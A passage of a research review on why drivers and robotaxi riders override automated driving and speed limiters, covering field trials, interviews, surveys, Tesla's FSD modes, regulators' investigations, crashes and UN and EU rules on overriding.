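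Owners also choose when to use automation, so override records leave out roads on which they never switch it on. For example, a driver who finds a car timid at roundabouts can turn the automation off before reaching one, without being recorded as dissatisfied. Super Cruise owners were about twice as likely to engage the system in completely free-flowing traffic as when traffic flowed freely only half the time. By contrast, *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions* (Stapel, Happee and colleagues, 2022) found that Tesla and BMW users relied on automation most in slow, stop-and-go traffic.

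### Who overrides a speed limiter

Intelligent speed assistance provides a cleaner measure of the wish to speed. The driver controls the car as usual, but the system takes the speed limit from a map and stops the car from accelerating past it. In a British trial reported in *Executive Summary of Project Results* (Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues, 2008), 79 people each drove a modified Skoda for six months. The limiter was on for all but the first and last months. Drivers could override it by pressing a button on the steering wheel or pushing the accelerator to the floor. The limiter came back on when they slowed to the speed limit or entered a zone with a different limit.

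The drivers covered 352,109 km with the limiter on. Rowe, Maurice-Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding intentions to override intelligent speed assistance prior to widespread availability*, report that drivers overrode it for 16% of that distance on 70 mph roads, 13% on 20 mph roads, and 7% to 8% on 30, 40 and 50 mph roads. The 20 mph figure is unreliable because those roads made up less than 1% of all the driving in the trial.

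Lai, Chorlton and Carsten (2007), in *Overall Field Trial Results*, conclude that there was a tendency for "those who need [the limiter] most to use it least." Young drivers overrode it more than older ones, and men more than women. Drivers who had said beforehand that they intended to speed also overrode it more on fast roads, but behaved much like everyone else on 30 mph roads. People driving for work overrode it less than private motorists on 30 mph roads and more on 70 mph roads.

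Drivers did not override the limiter for most of the distance on every type of road, and it substantially reduced speeding on most of them. They could press the override button at any time, but having to press it again in each new speed zone apparently stopped a lot of casual speeding. The override shares understate how often drivers exceeded the limit, because the limiter let the car run slightly over it on flat or downhill roads. When the researchers switched the limiter off for the last month, much of the speeding returned.

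By the end, participants were less likely to believe that speeding would get them to their destination sooner, but more likely to believe that it would make them feel good. If they were right about themselves, some drivers override a cautious car because they enjoy driving fast. Participants also felt less safe with the limiter when overtaking or in fast-moving traffic, so others may have sped up because they thought it was safer. Of the participants, 56% approved of making the limiter compulsory for all drivers, though some of them must have overridden it themselves.

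### Gentle ratings and fast driving

Most people in the rating experiments liked gentle cars best, yet many drivers on real roads override the car to go faster. Both findings can hold because a car can accelerate and brake gently and still travel at 105 km/h where the limit is 100. About 22% of the Porsche commuters' overrides were for a speed above the limit on a straight road, but only 2.3% were for stronger acceleration. A smooth car that cruised a little faster would have satisfied many of these commuters. Several of the rating experiments, including Haselberger and colleagues' experiment on cornering and lane position, also barely tested cruising speed.

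Where people sit also matters. Most people in the rating experiments were in a passenger's position, whereas the Porsche commuters sat behind the wheel with a foot near the accelerator, so they could act on dislikes too small to lower a rating. Outside the moments when they intervened, 13 of the 17 commuters were satisfied with the function.

The drivers also knew the car and the road. In preliminary tests, Schwager and colleagues found that people drove more cautiously on unfamiliar routes and used an unfamiliar system more cautiously, so they recruited experienced users for the main study. Participants in a simulator are usually new to the car they are rating. Some might want it to drive faster after a month, as they learn what it can handle.

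Commuters also have a reason to arrive on time, whereas people in most rating experiments gained nothing by arriving early. When Rowe and colleagues asked 22 drivers what would affect whether they overrode a speed limiter, 14 mentioned running late. Nobody recorded whether the Porsche commuters were late. Researchers could use future logs to test whether drivers override more when they are late, by comparing trips that began later than usual with the same driver's other trips.

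Finally, the road studies disagree with each other partly because they count different things.

| Record | What counts as an override | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Schwager and colleagues | Any pedal press, change of set speed or cancellation | Changes to the gap setting |
| Wang and Zhou | The automation switching off | Accelerator presses that leave it on |
| Yang and colleagues | The automation switching off, then at least 10 s of manual driving | Brief overrides |
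| Carsten and colleagues | Distance driven with the limiter overridden | Speeding that the limiter allows |

Braking usually switches the automation off, but pressing the accelerator often does not, so a dataset of switch-offs includes most drivers who want the car to slow down and misses many who want it to speed up. In the looming analysis, 209 of the 308 takeovers began with the brake and 15 with the accelerator, but all of them happened while the car was closing on another vehicle, when braking is the natural response. Porsche's engineers counted every touch of the accelerator and the speed lever, so they were bound to find more cases of drivers wanting to go faster.

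To separate these explanations, researchers could lend commuters a car, vary its cruising speed and smoothness independently, and collect ratings and overrides on the same trips. If speed and smoothness are separate preferences, raising the cruising speed should reduce accelerator presses, while making the car jerkier should lower its ratings without reducing accelerator presses. Giving a passenger in the next seat a button to request more or less speed would show how much overriding depends on being the driver.

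## What drivers and riders say in interviews and surveys

Interviewers can ask drivers why they overrode the automation. A vehicle log looks much the same whether a driver pressed the accelerator because the car behind was uncomfortably close or because they were late for work. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, analysed interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, the test version of what Tesla now calls Full Self-Driving (Supervised). They recruited these users in North America through Tesla forums and social media. Of the interviewees, 91% were men and 30% were engineers. Tesla has replaced the software many times since, so the interviews are better evidence about why people override than about how its cars drive today.

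Nordhoff and De Winter used the answers to build a model that covers the driver, the automation and other people. Drivers switch the automation off when they doubt that it can handle the situation or dislike what it is doing. The automation switches itself off when its sensors suggest that the driver is inattentive, or when the driver goes too fast. Passengers and other road users influence the driver when they complain or when the driver guesses what they are thinking. Earlier models mostly left out passengers and other road users.

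The automatic shutdowns can cause overrides. Several interviewees complained that Autopilot cut out when they exceeded about 80 mph, for example to pass a lorry, and some said it then stayed unavailable until they had parked. One driver switched it off before speeding past other cars and switched it back on afterwards. A log would record this as an ordinary takeover, although the driver did it partly to avoid being locked out.

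### Overriding for other people's sake

Some drivers overrode the car to avoid embarrassment. One switched the Beta off before a turn because a woman was standing on the corner with her dog. The driver thought the car would probably miss her, but feared it would turn so badly that she would blame the driver. Someone reading only the log would probably assume the driver was protecting a pedestrian.

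Others worried about the drivers behind them. One felt anxious when the car stopped completely before a roundabout with someone behind, and tapped the accelerator to get it moving. Another rarely intervened unless a following driver was getting frustrated. These drivers may not have minded the car's pace themselves. One added that an annoyed driver might do something unsafe, so speeding up could be partly a precaution.

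Another interviewee switched Autopilot off in queues, moved forward until the gap matched everyone else's, and switched it back on. Closing the gap saves almost no time, but it makes the car look normal to the people around it.

Researchers could test this explanation with logs that include rear-sensor data. If drivers press the accelerator to placate the people behind them, then at a given junction they should press it more when a car is close behind than when the road is empty.

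Some passengers objected to the automation. One man's wife told him to get the divorce papers if he used the Beta with her in the car again. Another driver's wife disliked its jerky reactions, and a third refused to put up with the alarms. In the published quotations, no interviewee described a passenger complaining that the car was slow. Some drivers responded by leaving the automation off whenever their family was in the car, so their override records would contain nothing about those trips.

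Interviewees also took over for reasons that didn't involve other people. Some did so when they were in a hurry, including one who found the Beta more cautious than their own driving and another who said it was too law-abiding when they were running late. Others enjoyed driving. One liked to switch Autopilot off at the front of a queue at traffic lights, accelerate hard, and switch it on again at normal speed. Automation that drives faster might satisfy drivers in a hurry, but someone who wants to drive a mountain road will take over however well the automation performs.

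Several interviewees left the Beta off when they were tired, because supervising it took more attention than they had to spare. They found it less tiring to drive themselves.

### Timid driving and dangerous driving

Many of the complaints about the Beta were that it drove too cautiously. It crept through junctions, waited too long at four-way stops, and hesitated before turns when the road was clear. One driver said they pressed the accelerator "more often than not" because the car was so slow at intersections. Two drivers blamed the US road-safety regulator, which had stopped Tesla from letting cars roll through stop signs, and one of them used the Beta less as a result.

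Other complaints were about dangerous driving. Drivers described cars that swerved towards a vehicle in the next lane, failed to slow for a red light, turned towards a woman at a crossing, or accelerated towards a moving train. If these descriptions are accurate, the overrides were clearly necessary.

The same kind of manoeuvre could produce either complaint.

| Situation | Complaint of timidity | Complaint of danger |
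|---|---|---|
| Creeping at a junction | The car misses its chance to go | It edges towards oncoming traffic |
| Braking for no visible reason | It slows on an empty desert road | The car behind could hit it |
| Stop signs | It waits when nobody is coming | It drives through without stopping |
| Changing lanes | It holds up traffic with its indicator on | It moves over in front of a fast motorcycle |

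More caution does not always make a car safer. One driver's car braked from 80 mph to about 40 on a clear motorway and was almost hit from behind. The driver then stopped using the system for about a month. Making the software quicker to brake for possible obstacles could cause more incidents like this.

Some drivers took over for reasons between dislike and fear. One was "pretty sure" the car would stop behind slowing traffic, but hit the brakes before it did about 80% of the time because it braked later than they would have. This fits Wang and Zhou's finding that drivers tend to take over when a car closes in faster than a human would. Nordhoff and De Winter accept that some of the takeovers their interviewees described may have been unnecessary, since nobody knows what the car would have done next.

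### Memory and enthusiasm

The Porsche commuters dictated a reason after every override, whereas the Tesla interviewees explained from memory, in general terms, why they switched the automation off. People remember a car that nearly hit a train better than routine taps on the accelerator, so dangerous events are probably over-represented in the interviews. Nordhoff and De Winter included a reason only if it came up at least five times, but they did not estimate how often drivers acted on it. The interviews are therefore good evidence that embarrassment leads to some overrides, but we can't tell from them whether it leads to 1% or 20%.

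People may also give the more respectable of two reasons. One interviewee said that Autopilot could not exceed the speed limit to get around another car safely, so the driver had to take over. This may be true, but a driver who just likes to go fast could give the same reason and believe it. The students in Basu's study could not reliably recognise recordings of their own driving, so people may not always know why they prefer one driving style to another.

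The interviewees were also unusual drivers. Some tried each new release on the same roads to see whether it had improved, and presumably overrode it partly to test it. Enthusiasts may forgive faults that would make an ordinary buyer give up, but they also look for faults, so it is hard to tell which way their answers are biased. Few of the interviewees were women, which matters because men overrode the limiter more than women did in the British speed-limiter trial.

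Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, also say that earlier research often over-represents technology enthusiasts and studies drivers instead of passengers. They ran field studies with 144 participants in automated vehicles in real traffic, and developed an app that let people rate their experience during the ride. They also measured signals such as heartbeat, breathing and voice, and found breathing, voice and camera recordings reliable and practical. Such methods depend less on memory, but a change in breathing does not show what a person objected to.

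### Riders who find the car slow

Studies of riders in real driverless taxis are recent and mostly small. Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 people in China in October and November 2025. All were aged 19 to 29, and 16 had used Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu. Deng and He also took 22 rides themselves.

The interviewees often found the cars too cautious. The cars kept giving way, and other drivers took advantage by cutting in front. One rider complained that the taxi drove perhaps another kilometre to make a legal U-turn where a human driver would have turned illegally. He wanted a middle ground in which the car could bend some rules slightly if passengers stayed safe, but he did not mention the safety of anyone outside the car.

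For *Exploring User Needs in Fully Driverless Robotaxis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took 30 first-time riders, aged 18 to 36, on a 15 km trip through Guangzhou in driverless cars run by the Chinese company Pony.ai, and asked them to say what they were thinking. Fifteen riders commented on the cautious driving style, and most of them liked it. But one said it might put them off using such a car when in a hurry, and another could accept the car's rigidity only because they would use it when they had plenty of time. The rides took place outside peak hours, and none of the riders had to be anywhere by a set time.

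One of Deng and He's interviewees, who had ridden in Pony.ai's cars, said much the same, "If you're in a hurry, you definitely wouldn't choose it." When a rider avoids a slow taxi, the operator loses a fare, but no override appears in the log.

Low fares may also make riders more patient. One interviewee paid seven or eight yuan for a trip that would have cost about 30 in an ordinary taxi, and she might have been less forgiving at the full fare.

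Riders sometimes found the cars too bold or too abrupt. In Guangzhou, 11 of the 30 described sudden braking, emergency steering or abrupt lane changes, and one lost trust because the car did not slow down on a hill. One of Deng and He's interviewees expected driverless taxis to be well behaved and was shocked when one suddenly cut in. Caution can also make a ride rough. Another rider, in Wuhan, found that the taxi kept braking hard because other drivers pulled in front of it. J.D. Power (2023), a market-research company, surveyed 408 people in Phoenix and San Francisco who had ridden in a driverless taxi or seen one. Those who thought the taxis drove better than humans pointed to their obedience to traffic laws, while those who thought they drove worse mentioned collisions and abrupt, unnecessary stops.

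These opinions may not last, because operators change their driving policies. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that Waymo's cars, long known for extreme caution, had begun to make illegal U-turns and accelerate hard as soon as a light turned green. Riders who complained of timidity in 2023 might now complain that the cars are too aggressive.

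### The control riders ask for

Several of Deng and He's interviewees wanted driving modes, such as a fast one for urgent trips and a relaxed one for other times. One wanted to tell the car in ordinary language that he was in a hurry and did not care about comfort, or that an elderly or pregnant passenger needed a smoother ride.

One woman who had taken 20 to 30 rides thought it might be safer not to offer a choice of speed. She reasoned that if she made the car go faster and it then failed to react in time, the crash would be entirely her responsibility. She was worried about an accident, whereas people in the virtual parking experiment by Stampf and colleagues faced the prospect of a small fine, which deterred few of them.

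Riders also wanted a way to get help. One asked for a physical emergency button that would work without a network connection, and another had looked for an emergency button and found none. On one of the researchers' own rides, the car began to drive abnormally slowly. The researcher panicked, wanted to get out, and eventually found a phone icon on the screen to reach a remote operator, who stopped the car. Slow driving usually annoys riders, but it frightened this one because it suggested that something had gone wrong and the car gave no explanation.

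### Whether trust grows with use

Thirty riders in Guangzhou rated their trust every two minutes. Over the trip, it rose for 11 of them, fell for one, stayed constant for two and went up and down for 16. Wang and colleagues conclude that trust generally increased, although those 16 riders showed no steady trend. Riders who explained a rise most often mentioned cautious, smooth driving. When trust fell, it was usually because of a manoeuvre that the rider had not expected or could not understand. Caution therefore seems to help trust even when it makes the trip longer.

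The evidence over longer periods is mostly anecdotal. One of Deng and He's interviewees, who had taken more than 100 rides, said that his early worries about lost signals or flat batteries had faded because neither had happened. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes how firefighters woke a man in Los Angeles who had dozed off on his way home from a party. Riders who fall asleep may trust the car, but late at night they may just be tired.

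Larger surveys find that people who have ridden in automated vehicles are much more comfortable with them than other people are. In J.D. Power's *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024), 76% of people who had ridden in a driverless taxi were confident about riding in an automated vehicle, 56 percentage points more than in the general population. TBD National Center's *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, a weighted survey of 8,567 people by a research centre at the University of Texas, reports that past riders were roughly three times as likely as others to feel comfortable riding alone. But people who already trust the technology are more likely to try it, and those who dislike their first ride may not take another. To measure how much riding changes people's attitudes, researchers would need to offer free rides to a random half of a group and compare the two halves.

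### Public opinion on control and speed

Most Americans are still wary of driverless cars. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026 how comfortable they would be riding in one, 71% answered "not too" or "not at all", 16% "somewhat", and 7% "very" or "extremely". J.D. Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), based on a survey of 2,898 vehicle owners in April 2026, found fewer than one in four comfortable. The most common concern was personal safety, which 60% mentioned. Few Americans have ridden in a driverless car, so most don't know from experience whether the cars feel slow.

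People want to be able to take over. In the Texas survey, three in four wanted to be able to take manual control of an automated vehicle "if something goes wrong". *Americans Support Minimum Safety Standards for Driverless Cars* (Goldin, 2018) reports an American poll for a road-safety campaign group in which 75% opposed disconnecting the steering wheel and pedals while a computer was driving.

Both questions make people think of emergencies. Someone who wants a brake in case the car fails may not want to make it go faster, so these answers are much clearer evidence that people want necessary overrides than that they want preference overrides.

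No representative survey appears to have asked whether people would choose an assertive driving mode, and evidence about speed limits is indirect. Streetsblog USA's *Survey* (2024) reports that more than 60% of American drivers would accept a system in ordinary cars that reads the speed limit and alerts them when they exceed it. Robohub's *Should autonomous cars be allowed to speed?* (2014) asked how strictly an automated car in a city should follow the limit. Its respondents were readers who chose to answer, long before most people could ride in an automated car.

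A simple question about speeding could also mislead, because many people in the online study by Stampf and colleagues who did not want the automated car to speed said they would have driven faster themselves. Pollsters would need to ask separately how the car should drive by default and whether the person inside should be able to change that. They should also specify who would be liable for a crash in the faster mode, since some people who want that mode might not choose it if they were liable.

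## Product decisions, incidents and the rules on overriding

Tesla already sells driving modes that exceed the speed limit, and American drivers who select one are liable for the speeding. The company has repeatedly changed how much its drivers can decide. It once let cars roll through stop signs and later removed the maximum-speed setting, but drivers have always been able to press the accelerator.

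### Rolling through stop signs

In October 2020, Tesla gave test users of Full Self-Driving (FSD) a function that let the car roll through some junctions without stopping. It worked only where every approach had a stop sign and a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car also had to be moving at no more than 5.6 mph and to detect no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Many people drive like this at empty junctions. If a car brakes and accelerates at 2 m/s², rolling through at 5.6 mph instead of stopping saves a little over a second, plus any time it would have spent stopped.

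The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, objected to Tesla's rolling-stop function. Tesla met the agency twice in January 2022, then recalled 53,822 cars and turned the function off with a software update. The company knew of no crashes caused by the function. The law requires a full stop, so NHTSA did not accept the function even though drivers could have braked at any rolling stop.

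Speeding was treated more leniently. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars, partly because the software might not respond enough to changes in the speed limit or properly account for drivers setting a speed above it. Tesla updated the software, but drivers could still choose to exceed the limit.

### Five modes in place of a speed setting

Version 14 of FSD, released in October 2025, replaced the user-set maximum speed with five driving modes called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. Tesla described Mad Max as offering "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than Hurry, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. Drivers therefore can't choose the higher speeds without the more frequent lane changes. Many may want to, since the Porsche commuters often overrode their cars to cruise faster but rarely to accelerate harder.

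Software updates also change how the modes behave, so someone who chose Standard because it suited them may find the car driving faster without having changed a setting. After version 14.2.1, a reviewer for Teslarati, a website that covers the company, found that Hurry seemed to go no more than 10 mph over the limit on highways and that the gaps between neighbouring modes had grown too large. According to News18a, some owners complain that Standard drives too fast, while others find that Mad Max sometimes stays below the speed limit.

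### Whether the driver has time to intervene

Drivers soon reported on social media that Mad Max exceeded speed limits, and NHTSA asked Tesla for information about it. Carrier Management (2025) quotes the agency's position that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle".

NHTSA had opened a wider investigation earlier that month. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, among an estimated 2,882,566 cars. Most reports described cars running red lights or entering the opposing lane. The investigators accept that the driver is responsible, so they are concentrating on whether FSD makes some manoeuvres too unexpectedly for the driver to supervise them.

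The time a driver has to intervene depends on the manoeuvre. Suppose a car waiting at a red light sets off at 2 m/s². A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² stops it within 3 m, probably before it reaches the crossing traffic. Now suppose the car moves into the opposing lane at 40 mph while another car approaches at the same speed. The gap between them shrinks by 54 m in the 1.5 seconds the driver takes to react. The driver may not be able to brake in time, even though the brake works as well as it did at the red light.

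By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) requires Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened adequately. It also requires a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including the driver's steering, braking and accelerator inputs. These records could help investigators distinguish crashes in which the driver overrode the system too late from those in which the driver never reacted. NHTSA later gave Tesla until 13 April 2026 to answer questions about its tests and software changes.

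NHTSA's information request covers violations involving red lights, opposing lanes, improper lane use and railway crossings, but not speeding. The agency can add other violations if it receives evidence of them. Its detailed questions are about errors that almost no driver would want, whereas some drivers choose Mad Max because it is fast.

In a separate investigation, NHTSA is examining how FSD detects and responds to poor visibility. It has upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage before a possible recall. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* describes crashes in that investigation in which the system did not detect the poor visibility until just before impact. A driver who relied on a warning from the car would also have had almost no time to take over in these crashes.

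### Tesla's refusal to restore the speed setting

In July 2026, a writer for the electric-vehicle news site Electrek (2026) asked Tesla to bring back the old speed setting. The writer argued that if Tesla held drivers accountable for the car's speed, it should let them set it. Until then, the writer planned to use FSD on highways and drive manually on side streets.

Tesla refused to provide a maximum speed control. On 3 August 2026 its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, posted that "max speed control is an anti pattern", a programmers' term for a common solution that creates more problems than it solves. He said Tesla was working on learning users' implied preferences instead. Teslarati reports that the decision confused owners, and that drivers often switch FSD off because it is travelling at the wrong speed.

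Elluswamy's post doesn't explain what is wrong with a maximum speed, but there are possible reasons. A driver might set a high maximum on the motorway and forget to lower it in the next town. A low maximum could make the car too slow for fast traffic. Having to keep changing the maximum would also leave the driver doing part of the job they bought the software to do.

However, a driver who is liable for speeding needs an easy way to slow the car down. Without the old setting, they can try a slower mode, whose speed they cannot specify, or brake and drive manually. If the car has misread a sign, neither choice is as convenient as setting the right speed. Researchers at the University of Queensland (2026) who used FSD for 100 days found that it had trouble with time-restricted limits, such as those outside schools, among other things.

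Tesla could protect drivers from unwanted tickets just by letting them set a maximum speed at or below the limit. This would not satisfy owners who used the old setting to go a little faster, but their complaint is about convenience or autonomy, not unfair blame.

Removing the setting has probably increased takeovers too, because the setting worked much like the speed buttons that participants preferred to a full takeover on the virtual trip to the bakery. News18a describes unexpected speed as a common reason for taking over from FSD, but this seems to be based on owners' accounts. Tesla has not published takeover counts from before and after the change.

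Drivers do get speeding tickets, even if they say the car was driving itself. TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'* reports that police in Parker, Colorado, released a video of an officer stopping a Tesla going 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. The driver told the officer that Autopilot had been driving, and the police replied that "driver assistance technology does not replace the driver". If the driver was telling the truth, they had either failed to make a necessary override or been happy to let the car speed, and the ticket would be the same in both cases.

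### A Belgian test in 30 km/h zones

European regulators have had to decide whether to allow Tesla's FSD, which sometimes speeds. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it in April 2026 after examining it for more than a year and a half. In its explanation of the approval, RDW describes FSD as driver assistance and says the driver "remains responsible and must always remain in control". Belgium became the fifth EU country to allow the system, according to newmobility.news' *Flanders allows Tesla’s FSD Supervised on public roads (update)* (2026).

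In July 2026 the Belgian group johanna.be, which campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, drove a Model 3 with FSD for about 400 km over three days. It published the results in September as *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026). In Brussels, the car exceeded the limit on 55% of the road segments in 30 km/h zones, averaging 44 km/h on those segments. It also exceeded the 20 km/h limit in 42% of the residential zones.

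These percentages represent 16 of 29 segments and 5 of 12 residential zones, according to Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally*. Carscoops reports that 44 km/h is the average of the highest speeds on the 16 segments, so the car usually drove more slowly. The testers had chosen Standard mode and set the speed offset to zero, so they had not asked the car to speed.

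The difference between 30 and 44 km/h is large for a pedestrian. With a one-second delay and braking at 8 m/s², a car travelling at 30 km/h stops in under 13 m. Over the same distance, a car that starts at 44 km/h has barely begun to brake and is still doing about 43 km/h. The testers cite the World Health Organization's estimate that a pedestrian is almost six times as likely to die when hit at 44 km/h as at 30.

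The car also showed its supervising driver a speed limit that was too high on about 90% of the segments. It often recognised the 30 km/h sign, then went back to displaying 50. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) reports that the testers compare this to a passenger who keeps assuring the driver that the limit is 50. A driver who missed the sign would have no reason to brake, and one who saw it might wonder whether the displayed limit was correct.

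Belgian law forbids drivers to overtake cyclists on designated cycle streets. Landymore (2026), in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*, reports that the car repeatedly tried to overtake on the six cycle streets where it was tested, and that the supervising driver had to abort the manoeuvre several times. These overrides were necessary, and only a driver who knew the rules for cycle streets could have made them. The car also displayed the wrong speed limit on all six streets. However, Landymore adds that it was generally courteous to cyclists and often let them go first.

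The test used one car with one version of the software, on roads that a campaign group chose, so the percentages may not hold for Belgium as a whole. But the testers published videos, and even a few such failures matter when regulators rely on the driver to correct them. RDW said it would consider the findings as part of its monitoring. A spokesman for the Flemish transport ministry replied that the driver "remains 100% responsible" and must be ready to step in if the system misapplies a traffic rule.

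Tesla published a study the same month reporting that cars with FSD do not speed excessively and match the speed of surrounding traffic. Both findings could be true, because if most drivers in Brussels do 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, a car that matches them will be speeding. The campaigners want the software to obey the posted limit even then.

Drivers choose when to use the automation, which is a problem for Tesla's wider safety evidence as well as for override records. In *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for the European approval, Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide comparisons do not control for congestion, weather, time of day or traffic complexity. RDW also relied on its own tests, and its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* mentions more than 1,000 test runs.

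In June 2026, Sweden's Transport Administration urged the EU to vote against FSD unless Tesla disabled the feature that lets the car exceed speed limits, according to newmobility.news' *La Suède demande à l'UE de rejeter le système FSD de Tesla* (2026). Landymore reports that by mid-November, around a dozen countries had granted provisional approval, Germany's transport minister had promised to support approval across the EU, and Tesla had agreed to rename the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe.

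### Crashes with a foot on the accelerator

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on and his foot on the accelerator. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph in a 45 mph zone and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

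Autopilot combined cruise control, which managed speed and could brake for obstacles, with automated steering. While McGee pressed the accelerator, the cruise control would not brake, but the steering still kept the car in its lane. He therefore had to brake himself, while the steering made it seem safe to look away. At 62 mph, the car travelled 28 m every second that he searched for the phone.

McGee testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. He probably did not think that pressing the accelerator would give up that protection. A driver can override the car out of a preference for going faster without understanding that this also changes what the car will do in an emergency.

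In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was solely at fault because he was speeding, had overridden Autopilot and was not watching the road. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, with Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

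Jurors do not give reasons, so nobody knows how much the accelerator press counted against McGee compared with the dropped phone. But the verdict shows that a manufacturer can still be partly liable for how it designed and described a system that the driver overrode. The philosophers' tracing condition also supports holding Tesla partly responsible, since its engineers understood what the pedal did and McGee apparently did not.

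Another Tesla driver overrode FSD by pressing the accelerator to 100% in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026. *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how the Model 3, with FSD on, went straight through a junction at the end of a residential street and into a house, killing someone inside. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph where the limit was 30 mph.

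The driver, Michael Butler, told police he had passed out while using the system. Investigators found searches on his phone for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough" and "Tesla FSD too timid", according to The Next Web. Covering Katy reports that prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July. The victim's family has sued him and Tesla.

This fatal crash may not have been a preference override. The searches are evidence that Butler found FSD too cautious, but not that he pressed the pedal for that reason. Someone who passes out can also press a pedal to the floor, and drivers sometimes mistake the accelerator for the brake. The Next Web concludes that the finding clears FSD in this crash, but the Safety Board has not yet determined a probable cause.

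Whatever Butler's reason for overriding FSD, the system did not prevent the car from reaching more than twice the speed limit. A manufacturer could program a car to question or limit a full press of the accelerator on a street that is about to end. The manufacturer would then have to be sure that the map was right and the driver was not trying to escape from something.

### Waymo's more assertive driving

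Waymo's riders have no accelerator, so a change in the company's driving policy affects every rider's trip. Bindley (2025) reports that its taxis made illegal U-turns and quick starts. Waymo explained that it had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive", and a product director said this was necessary to expand the service in a city as busy as San Francisco. A car that gives way to everybody can hold up the traffic behind it and may never get through a crowded junction.

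Those reasons concern traffic and business growth. Riders may benefit from quicker trips, but none of them chose the new driving style, and those who preferred the old one cannot switch back. Some of the illegal manoeuvres may have been errors rather than part of the policy. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket.

Hogan reports that when California barred Waymo's taxis from its freeways in November 2026, regulators cited their behaviour around closed lanes and construction zones, and an incident at a rolling road block. Police cars were weaving slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic, and a Waymo tried to drive past them. Later that month, Waymo recalled its taxis to fix how they handled closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person was directing traffic. The fix was a software update, so the taxis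 stayed in service on other roads.

Hogan attributes these problems to the social side of driving. A human driver who has never seen a rolling road block will probably slow down behind the police anyway, but software may have no rule for it. Hogan does not link the incidents to the change to a more assertive driving style, and neither do the regulators in the reasons he reports. The new style could in principle have made such incidents more likely, but a timid car can also misread a police officer's signals.

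Riders could have helped in some of these situations, since many Californians would know what the weaving police car meant. But a taxi that accepted their advice would also need a way to reject bad advice. Hogan raises a similar problem with people outside the car, asking what should happen if someone who is not a police officer waves the taxi through a red light.

Tesla now runs driverless taxis too, some without pedals. It began commercial service with its Cybercab in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified a car without a permanently attached brake pedal, accelerator or steering wheel (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (NHTSA, 2026)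 lists four reports and no crashes.

### What the law lets users override

The rules on overriding depend mainly on whether the person in the driving seat is still legally the driver. Under UN Regulation 171, the person supervising a Level 2 system is the driver and can always override it. Amendments adopted in 2025 allow some systems to begin manoeuvres on their own, but the driver remains responsible.

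FSD does not completely fit this regulation. Tesla therefore also used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval regulation, which lets one country provisionally approve new technology that does not fit existing rules. Other countries can then accept the approval on their own territory, as Belgium did, until the EU decides for all its members.

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. Since 2023, it has allowed them to operate at up to 130 km/h. The driver can override such a system by steering, or by braking harder than it does. Pressing the accelerator may also override it, but must not cause the system to break the regulation's requirements, which include obeying local traffic rules. Someone who wants to speed must therefore take over the driving.

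Regulation 157 also lets the system reduce or ignore a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision. This makes sense because the driver may have been reading a moment earlier and grabbed the wheel without looking. The regulation does not cover liability for crashes. In Germany, for example, the car's registered keeper is liable for the damage even when not at fault, and the driver can also be liable for failing to take over when they should have.

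In January 2026 a UN working group approved a draft regulation for a much wider range of automated driving systems, including driverless ones, and submitted it for a June vote.

The EU also requires speed assistance in ordinary cars. Since July 2024, every new car sold there has had to have a system that warns the driver about speeding or resists when the driver presses the accelerator. Under the General Safety Regulation, the system must let the driver exceed the speed it prompts. Drivers can also switch it off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car. The system is weaker than the limiter in the British trial, so that trial's reductions in speeding may not carry over to these cars.

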